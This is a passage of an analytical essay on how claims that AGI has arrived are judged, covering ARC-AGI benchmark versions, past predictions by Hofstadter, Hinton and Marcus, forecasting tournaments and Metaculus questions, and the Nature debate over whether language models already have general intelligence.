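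Other teams have since reported perfect or nearly perfect scores with an older model. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with an Nvidia harness, and the software project Strands Agents claims 99.95% for the same model. The Strands harness lets the model search its own records and write programs, which the human volunteers couldn't do. To show that a high score on the public games proves nothing, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

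### What a pass was supposed to mean

Chollet publicly changed his mind after o3's success in 2024, and he didn't blame the puzzles. In a statement that Willison (2024) quoted, he called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said that all intuition about AI would need updating. The foundation's 2026 paper credits ARC-AGI-1 with detecting the arrival of reasoning models and reports that language models without extended reasoning still do badly on it. If so, Chollet had been right to doubt that size alone would be enough.

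That December Chollet also gave a rule for when to stop: we will know AGI is here when nobody can still make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Three weeks after o3's result, he and Knoop wrote in a foreword for ARC Prize (2025) that many such tasks remained and that future versions would aim to shrink the gap towards zero. The rule dates from the month o3 passed the first version, so it can't show that he had always regarded that version as only a step, though it does count as precommitment for the second and third versions.

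The foundation treats rising scores on the second version as confirmation that models had become good at reasoning. But the same paper argues that companies had, deliberately or not, trained models on so much ARC-like material that the scores overstated general ability. As evidence, it notes that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by ARC's own numbering while solving a puzzle, using 3 for green, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This shows that the model had been trained on ARC material, but not how much this raised its scores.

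Cognizant's experiment is better evidence that specialised training can be enough to score well on the first version. Its researchers trained a tiny model from scratch on ARC puzzles alone. Training it and producing its answers took about four hours in total on a single chip. The model solved about 76% of a public set of version 1 puzzles, close to o3's score on a different set, but only about 17% of version 2. Nobody would call this model generally intelligent, so replacing the first version was a correction, although the foundation did it a year and a half before this result appeared.

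The foundation also used what it had learned to design the third version. It published only 25 games, kept 110 hidden, and made the hidden games different in kind from the public ones. In Lakatos's terms this change is progressive, because it leads to a prediction that could fail, that a system prepared with the public games would do badly on the hidden ones.

The foundation and Chollet described what scores on the third version would show before any machine did well on it. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. He expected machines to master the test in about a year, and said scores would rise fast if large laboratories targeted it. In April the foundation wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It added that a score of 100% would mean a machine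 had completed every level at least as efficiently as the median successful human.

In September, when OpenAI president Greg Brockman was calling the benchmark saturated, the foundation reported that Astra had used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It praised the model for turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules. But it said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

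That is consistent with the stopping rule, under which passing one version was never sufficient, but it is harder to reconcile with the publicity. If the gap proved that AGI hadn't arrived, closing it removes that proof, though it doesn't prove that AGI has arrived. And a test can warn us that AGI has arrived only if passing it is nearly sufficient. People who remember the announcement in March can fairly complain that the test has now been passed and its makers say this doesn't signal AGI.

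### Whether there will always be another gap

In the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, one contributor predicted after ARC-AGI-3's release that language models would start scoring high, Chollet would say that companies had gamed the test, and he would release ARC-AGI-4. The foundation's paper makes it easy to accuse the organisation of moving the goalposts, since it calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target". An organisation that exists to find tasks that machines fail can try many ideas and keep only those tasks, so it will probably find some however capable machines become.

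One test of the charge is whether gaps between people and machines are getting harder to find. The first version lasted five years before o3's result. A model passed 90% on the second within sixteen months, and Astra reached 99.9% on the third in a little over five months, though only with the Provider Adapter. The tasks have also become harder for people, going from puzzles that take half a minute to games that take several minutes and that most attempts don't finish. The foundation would have had little reason to choose harder tasks if it could always find easy ones that machines fail. This suggests that very short, easy puzzles that machines fail are running out, although three versions are not many to judge from.

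The stopping rule is vague about how easy a task has to be for people and how hard designers must try before they give up. The foundation's threshold for the third version, two people in about ten, is already a loose reading of "easy". Designers could preserve the gap in a fourth version by stretching the word further, to include games that only one person in twenty could finish.

Requiring no gap at all is also a problem. In 2025 the project team wrote, as quoted by The Decoder, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." This makes closing the gap a necessary condition for AGI, so a single kind of task that people find easy and machines don't is enough to deny it. Most people can tell red from green at a glance, but nobody thinks colour-blind people lack general intelligence. Chollet can reply that he defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as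 a human can. One missing skill does matter by that definition, but the remaining gap might then be very small, and we might learn little from it about how capable the machine is.

Who controls the test also matters. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, suggests asking of any criterion for AGI who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies results, which outsiders can check them, and who may revise it. The ARC Prize Foundation writes the tests, runs them, certifies the scores and changes the rules, and its importance depends partly on there being a gap to measure. But it also takes money from AI companies, which usually want high scores, and it announced that five of them were sponsoring the third version. Three outside academics, including Melanie Mitchell, review its methods but not each result, and the foundation publishes its testing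 software and recordings of the games.

The foundation's conduct so far doesn't suggest a fixed bias against machines. Its testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but the Astra runs with published prices cost between about $17,000 and $48,000. If the foundation broke its rule, it did so to allow a fuller test of a machine's abilities.

Alberto wrote in July 2026 that the team was already working on ARC-AGI-4. In late November, ARC Prize still listed only three versions in the testing policy on its website, but said new ones would appear roughly once a year, partly because companies' systems gradually become exposed to the old tasks. The fourth version the contributor predicted hasn't appeared yet, but it probably will.

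The foundation could answer much of the charge of moving goalposts by publishing commitments before it tests any machine on the new version. It could state what share of ordinary people must finish a task for it to count as easy, which harness will supply the main comparison with people, and what it will say if a model passes within months. It should also name something outside the benchmark that a system scoring near zero won't be able to do. The third version lacked a clear prediction of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 but, with a different harness, beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training cutoff. The model could therefore learn an unfamiliar game despite its low ARC-AGI-3 score.

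## Comparing verdicts with what happened next

Verdicts such as "it isn't real intelligence" and "it's a real breakthrough" are hard to score because almost nothing that happens later would clearly contradict them. But critics usually expect the machine to keep failing at certain tasks, and enthusiasts usually expect it to take over certain work soon. If they name the task, the date and the person who will judge the result, others can later check whether they were right.

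Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of today's AI, has made both vague and precise predictions. On the day OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, Marcus called it impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but suspected that people would see "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". This is almost certain to come true, since any machine or person has trouble with some such tasks. It would be a risky prediction if he specified which tasks, how many and by when. His bet at the end of 2024 was far more precise.

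### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

In the 2022 Economist essay *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, Hofstadter described questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. It also gave October 2016 as the date when the Golden Gate Bridge crossed Egypt for the second time. Hofstadter, who had already been wrong about chess, called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He thought there were no concepts behind its answers, and that it impressed people because they asked it easy questions.

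Other people could test whether GPT-3 could tell sense from nonsense. If it couldn't, it should have kept inventing answers however they phrased the questions. Slides published by the National Academies, citing a 2023 article by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, show that GPT-3 replied "Nonsense" to the questions about the Channel and the bridge after it was told to answer nonsense questions that way.

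That reply isn't a complete refutation. The instruction told GPT-3 to expect nonsense, so it might have applied the label to anything unusual. To rule this out, a tester would have to mix in sensible questions about obscure facts, but the only sensible question on the slides is where the 1992 Olympics took place. Still, Hofstadter assumed that GPT-3 lacked an ability because it hadn't used that ability, which is the mistake Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight. He also hand-picked his examples, so they couldn't show how often GPT-3 failed.

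Hofstadter was more careful about the future. He accepted that systems combining language with sight and action might eventually recognise absurd questions. He thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, but admitted that his record of predictions wasn't impressive. He asked readers not to hold him to the estimate, because the world was changing faster than he had expected.

A year later Hofstadter had changed his mind about much of this. In Kim's podcast interview, *Doug Hofstadter*, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had once expected to wait hundreds of years for anything remotely like a human mind. Now part of him thought machines would eclipse people in five years, and part of him thought twenty. He felt he had to start accepting that chatbots' words had meaning, and therefore that chatbots had ideas, could think and were conscious to some degree.

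Hofstadter reached this conclusion by applying his old standard to new systems. He told Kim that he had argued in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world. He still noticed nonsense, and mentioned a "proof" by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false when n is 1. That summer, The Decoder (2023) reported, he called it a deep mistake to treat such systems as perfectly reliable authorities about the world. These criticisms are compatible with his conclusion, since people also think and are often unreliable.

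### Hinton and the radiologists

Enthusiasts have made equally confident mistakes. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

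The ten years in Hinton's forecast end in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025 and that demand for them was growing fast. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of an article in the magazine Works in Progress, suggests why. AI models have beaten radiologists on benchmark tests since 2017, but can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy at a different hospital. Radiologists also spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. Hinton's forecast failed as a prediction about the job, though it came true almost at once if it was about benchmark scores.

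According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The admission does him credit, but he lowered his criterion after the first deadline had passed. If he expected machines to take over only image analysis, which is about a third of radiologists' work, there would have been little reason to stop training radiologists. Nobody can show that he was wrong about the direction unless he sets a new date.

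Hinton now expects a combination of AI and a radiologist to interpret most medical images, and he has some evidence for this. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes an AI tool for kidney images that a Mayo Clinic radiologist helped to build. It saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each image.

A more sceptical forecast from the same period was more accurate. The economist Joshua Gans heard Hinton's remark in person and later co-wrote *Prediction Machines*, which listed five roles people would keep in radiology. Looking back, Gans wrote that AI had done well where detection took effort and the data were clean, but that such cases were a minority. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025.

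Researchers have also overclaimed in their own papers. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) cites a prominent 2018 paper that claimed machine translation had reached human parity. In Bowman's view, the claim severely overstated what the system could do, given what most people would expect of a human-level translator.

### Forecasts that people recorded in advance

Putting the same questions to many people beforehand and publishing all the results is fairer than collecting embarrassing quotations from the side one dislikes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* describes a tournament that the institute ran in 2022. The 169 participants were experts in various fields and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. By the time of the report, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

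Four of those questions were about AI test results. One was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The others were about scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

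| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Someone who gives an event a 2.3% chance hasn't ruled it out, so one such surprise proves little. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The superforecasters' olympiad forecast scores (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. Averaged over the four outcomes, the superforecasters score 0.82 and the experts 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

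The same advances in language models probably contributed to all four mistakes, so the mistakes aren't independent. The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and hydrogen, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

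Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Forecasters' accuracy had no clear connection with their views on long-term risks. So if someone predicted the olympiad result correctly, that is some reason to trust their forecasts of next year's test scores, but not much reason to trust their view on whether AI will endanger humanity.

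Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a survey about 2025 were roughly right on benchmarks. They underestimated the growth of AI revenue and overestimated how prominent AI would become as a public issue.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Forecasters can also bet money on a criterion. On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

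| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; master the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

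If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Each has promised to donate his share whatever happens, so in effect the winner decides where $22,000 goes. Brundage puts in $20,000, so he gains on average only if his chance of winning is above 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%. Marcus needs only about a 9% chance, but both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. In an early copy of *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance.

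Brundage can still win if machines fail two of the ten tasks. But three of the tasks require prize-winning work with little or no human help, so machines must do at least one of those even if they do the other seven. A reader commented that these three go well beyond AGI and that the terms probably favored Marcus. The two men agreed in advance that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but they didn't say that success on seven would be evidence against it. So a narrow win for Marcus wouldn't show that machines lack general intelligence.

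In his post about Astra on 3 September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten tasks. This was the view of a party to the bet, not a ruling by its judges, and the bet had almost sixteen months left. The judges may also count a task that nobody has attempted if they think someone could have done it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. GPT-5.6 Sol's success at Slay the Spire 2 is relevant to the video-game task, but success at one game doesn't show that a system can learn almost any game.

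Marcus and Brundage have already adjusted two tasks. They specified that the biographies and obituaries must match New York Times obituaries in length and quality. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they also limited the proofs to ones that rely on results in computer-checkable libraries or a limited amount of reading away from them. The AI must convert the proofs in all 20 papers. Long before the deadline, they announced that they were softening the proof task, which is how people should change a criterion if they have to.

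### Why Metaculus's date moved later

Since January 2020, Metaculus has asked its users when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. In its early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* used the name AGI for a single system that could do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
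- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge, such as WinoGrande;
- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus also required the system to be unified enough that it could, for example, explain its answers. It described all four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person, although one required a 75th-percentile score, which three quarters of students don't reach. "Weakly general" is a better name than AGI for a system that passes these tests, and Metaculus adopted it before any system had officially passed them.

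AI improved quickly, yet the median forecast moved later. The first row of the table comes from a Manifold prediction market question, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which recorded the Metaculus date when it opened. The next two rows come from copies of the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). The last comes from Metaculus's list of questions on AGI.

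| Time of forecast | Median date |
|---|---|
| When the Manifold market opened | 18 October 2025 |
| End of August 2025 | 19 April 2027 |
| End of October 2025 | 17 October 2027 |
| Late July 2026 | 23 August 2028 |

Much of the recent delay could come simply from time passing without success. In August 2025 the combined forecast gave a 25% chance of success by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Once January had passed without success, a forecaster who had learned nothing else should have moved the median to the midpoint of the remaining 75%, which is where the old forecast reached 62.5%. If the probability was spread evenly between April 2027 and June 2030, that point is in November 2028. An even spread probably makes this date somewhat too late, but by July another six months had passed, which pushes it later again. So the median of August 2028 doesn't show that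 forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI.

Another reason for delay is that some conditions depend on things other than ability. Somebody has to run the tests, and a company that trained its model on large parts of the web may not know how many SAT exams were in the training data. A prize named in the conditions can also disappear or change. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) ended in March 2025 with the answer "Ambiguous". A trader on Manifold argued that companies now train their models not to appear human, which could delay a Turing test result by years regardless of what the models can do.

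### Deciding whether a machine has met the conditions

Fixing a criterion in advance prevents some arguments about moving goalposts, but it can lead to arguments about wording instead. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of Metaculus's four conditions as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

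Someone who reads the conditions strictly can reject all three, because they belong to three different models and the question asks for one system. GPT-3 also scored 88.3% on the standard Winograd set, just short of 90%. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test rather than a Loebner contest, and Mollick would need to know what was in GPT-4's training data. These objections follow from the published wording, so nobody invented them to avoid conceding. But they have very little to do with what machines can do, and a newer model could probably meet the Winograd and SAT scores comfortably. If people disagree about a candidate, the early rules call for a majority vote by the question's author and two experts he chooses.

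Traders on Manifold's weak AGI market had the same problem. One bet against it because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. Another refused to bet because the outcome depended on agreement among industry experts, whom the trader considered biased. A second Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, is about Metaculus's more demanding question on general AI. Its creator will decide whether the system that meets that question's conditions deserves to be called AGI. If it doesn't, the conditions were too easy. At one point, before any machine had met them, traders gave this outcome a 76% chance, though only seven people had taken part.

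Forecasters can instead predict a group's opinion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, experts estimated when most members of the institute's own panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey's definition requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it happened by then, expected it in 2050. A vote gives the question a clear answer, but participants have to predict both what machines will do and how strictly their colleagues will apply the definition.

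People sometimes debate what a milestone would mean before AI reaches it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the institute's summary that the median superforecaster expects AI to beat top human forecasters on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, though people debate how significant that would be. Good Judgment objects that the full report is very different from this summary. Its business is human forecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but critics who explain now what the benchmark leaves out can't be accused of inventing the objection after the result.

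### What each mistake costs

Bowman uses "underclaiming" for statements that imply the best systems are much less capable than they are. He found that researchers often underclaim by citing old failures. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that small additions to a reading test fooled many systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 39 on the harder altered version, while a 2019 model scored 69. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as if it described current systems. In a sample of ten papers analysing language models at a 2021 conference, none examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and half studied only BERT. On one version of the Winograd challenge, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, but the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

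Bowman also warns against drawing conclusions from questions chosen because a model got them wrong. If a model makes any mistakes, a tester can collect them into a test on which it scores zero.

Researchers may play down a system's abilities to discourage harmful uses, but Bowman thinks this can easily backfire. Suppose a company screens job applications with a program and can see that the program works well for its purposes. If researchers tell the managers that the program doesn't understand language at all, the managers have little reason to trust them and may ignore their accurate warning that it is biased against some applicants. Underclaiming also leaves people less prepared for more capable systems, which could make surveillance and misinformation more effective.

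Overclaiming does harm too, as Bowman insists, because it encourages people to use unreliable systems where mistakes are serious. It can also mislead people who plan their lives around it. The physician who wrote about Hinton in The New Republic knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. Eight years after Hinton's remark, some centres had months-long imaging backlogs. A few students' choices can't explain a national shortage, but the shortage would have been worse if many more had taken his advice.

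Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate AI depends on the decision. A hospital considering replacing its radiologists should worry more about overestimating AI, while an agency preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks should worry more about underestimating it. The same official may face both kinds of decision, so leaning towards scepticism or enthusiasm in every case doesn't work as a precaution.

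Recent surveys suggest that experts have been too cautious, at least about test scores. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts from late 2025 for a benchmark of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. GPT-5.2 therefore beat the 2026 forecast by about three problems.

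The institute's spring 2026 survey gave a similar result on a different measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a software task a model can complete with 80% success, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

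## Judging the claim that general intelligence has arrived

Early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, that current language models have general intelligence. Their fields range from philosophy to computer science and linguistics. Seven months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a vaguer claim at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him on when people will later say AGI was created: "I think it's going to be about this time". He added that it might be about this model.

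Brockman predicted a future opinion and named no condition that Astra had met, so nobody can check his remark yet. But OpenAI has had a written definition of AGI since 2018, and it is fair to ask whether Astra meets it. The four academics' claim is easier to examine because they gave a definition and an argument.

### The argument in Nature

Chen and his co-authors start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, which the philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes in its discussion *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They then reject several conditions that they think people impose only on machines. The system needn't be perfect or know everything, because no person meets either condition. It also needn't work like a human brain or surpass people.

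Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence in the comment by Chen and his co-authors. At the first, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At the second, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields and shows competent practical and creative reasoning. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any human makes. Chen and his co-authors think leading language models have reached the first two levels. They add that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, and without looking inside their heads.

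This argument applies the same rule to people and machines, unlike many arguments on both sides. But much of the evidence at the first two levels comes from written questions with checkable answers, and developers train models on enormous amounts of such material. If that training raises scores without raising general ability to match, the passes share a flaw, and together they are weaker evidence than independent passes would be.

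We also have reason to accept weaker evidence from people. When a teenager wins a mathematics medal, we can safely assume that she remembers last week and could learn to work in a shop, because nearly everyone who can win a medal can do those things too. We don't have that experience with machines. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a similar point in the Daily Nous discussion. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but if they knew that many people were making convincing fakes, they would need to look harder, and asking for more evidence wouldn't be prejudice.

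Maudlin's analogy supports closer inspection, but he goes further and says that no output could be enough to show intelligence. Like Block, he imagines a lookup table that gives sensible replies to everything. He answers the objection that the table would be larger than the visible universe by saying that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller. This answer assumes that language models are unintelligent, which the argument was supposed to establish.

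### Bodies, autonomy and learning

Several of the comment's answers depend on what the definition was meant to include. Chen and his co-authors answer the objection that intelligence needs a body by saying that we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't diminish his mind. They say that demanding a body reflects a bias towards humans. Daniel Story, another reader at Daily Nous, found this puzzling, since they had defined general intelligence by what humans can do. They could answer that moving one's arms isn't a cognitive task, but then they need to say which human abilities are cognitive before they look at what machines lack.

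On autonomy, they accept that present models don't form independent goals and usually act only when a user starts a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine answering accurately but only when asked. Such an oracle would be intelligent in one ordinary sense, but it might not be AGI, because OpenAI's definition requires "highly autonomous systems". *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from discussing general intelligence to using the term AGI. Readers who accept that the models have general intelligence may still have good reason to deny that they are AGI.

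Critics also point out that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. The comment replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard plays just as well as one who took a single year. But Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently someone acquires skills, and by that definition the faster learner is more intelligent. The reply works only if intelligence is what a system can do, however fast it learned, and whether learning speed matters is one of the main things the two sides disagree about.

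Memory is a harder case. Most language models can't store what they learn in one conversation and build on it for months, which nearly every adult does without trying. David Duffy, who also commented at Daily Nous, compared models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, who may not remember earlier conversations. He thinks people with such conditions can still be generally intelligent. Most of us would agree, but we would also hesitate to hire them to run a six-month project. An employer and a philosopher could therefore accept the same facts and use the term "general intelligence" differently.

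### Whether a known mechanism rules intelligence out

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects that people and language models aren't comparable black boxes. We get the concept of intelligence from human minds, and we don't fully understand how they work. We do know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, even if their complexity makes individual outputs hard to trace. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains their behaviour well enough without appealing to intelligence. He says that establishing AGI would require evidence of behaviour that the mechanism couldn't fully explain.

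Vannacci adds that AGI is not impossible in principle, but his condition seems to make it so. Everything a machine does follows from its mechanism, so the better engineers understood a machine, the less likely it would be to qualify. As Minsky warned, people would fail the same test if science explained how their brains work. Vannacci could exempt people because they are the original example of intelligence, but then the test would apply only to machines. Researchers may also understand the mechanism less well than he suggests. Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, says that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

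Tech Policy Press published another reply, which describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible and produces the doubt needed to weigh evidence. Under that definition, neither a model's good answers nor its mistakes settle whether it is intelligent.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a stronger objection to method in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply published in Nature. They cite an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final classifications often agreed, but when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to decide, while the models tended to give confident verdicts. This objection identifies a process that the task requires and predicts when models will go wrong. However,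 the experiment is evidence only about the models it tested, and researchers could repeat it on newer ones.

Their subtitle, "Statistical approximation ≠ general intelligence", may also fit Astra less well than earlier models. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that it was extraordinarily vindicating to see an OpenAI product explicitly build and manipulate symbolic models of the world, as he had urged for nearly a decade. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, which nobody outside OpenAI could yet say. He also complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had received early access. He called his view very tentative. But if symbolic world models were an important part of what he thought earlier systems lacked, finding them in Astra should raise his estimate of it.

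### Whether anyone changed the definition

Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen's group of moving the goalposts nearer by redefining AGI. They say that the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that this meaning stayed broadly stable for years before some people weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do economically useful work. Definitions with known dates provide a way to check this accusation.

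Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He described systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed and can be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The definition in a 2007 book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin required a reasonable degree of "autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was created. Critics who ask for autonomy and success with new problems therefore didn't invent these conditions to exclude chatbots. But calling the definition "broadly stable" is too strong. Gubrud's description doesn't mention autonomy, and its emphasis on usefulness sounds rather like the economic definitions that Quattrociocchi and colleagues consider a later weakening. Aguilera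 Briones also notes that a survey about twenty years ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

The definition Chen's group uses is close to Geoffrey Hinton's, so they didn't invent an easier one either. According to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, Hinton asks for AI that does no worse than people at "nearly all of the cognitive things that humans do". Chen's group made this condition easier to meet when they applied it, by deciding that autonomy and efficient learning don't count. They gave reasons for each decision, so readers can see what they changed and judge whether they should have.

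Marcus's position also needs checking against *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which he published with 32 co-authors in October 2025. The paper criticises the term as a "constantly moving goalpost" and tries to settle its meaning by defining AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its tests include planning for a given goal, but they don't require a system to have lasting goals of its own. A few months later, Marcus and his two co-authors in the reply listed the lack of persistent goals among the reasons why current systems aren't AGI. That demand is older than both papers, and being one of 33 authors doesn't commit Marcus to every detail of the definition. Still, he should say whether a system that passed all of the 2025 tests without such goals would be AGI.

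Google DeepMind has changed the group of people it compares AI systems with. Its 2023 *Levels of AGI* framework uses skilled adults. The lowest level, "Emerging", means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and "Expert" means at least the 90th. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) adds that "Virtuoso" requires the 99th percentile and "Superhuman" requires a system to outperform everyone. In 2026 Burnell and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. On most tasks, the typical member of this group is easier to outperform than the typical skilled adult, so the standard is lower. But the proposal also tests ten separate mental faculties, and a system can no longer make up for a serious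 weakness in one with strengths in others.

Todd prefers the comparison with skilled people. He argues that beating a randomly chosen person isn't very interesting, since employers don't usually hire at random. He also says that a perfect score on the 2025 measure probably wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test. This makes his criterion harder to meet, but he stated it before any machine had passed.

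### What the evidence shows under each definition

Hendrycks and colleagues based their proposed measure on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's scores on many mental tests correlate. The measure gives equal weight to ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, reasoning, memory, vision and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

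GPT-5's low score is partly due to its results in hearing, vision, speed and memory storage, which someone sympathetic to the Nature comment might call human peculiarities. But it also fell short on the other abilities, where it scored 44 of 60 points, or 73%. Some of those tests still use pictures and sound.

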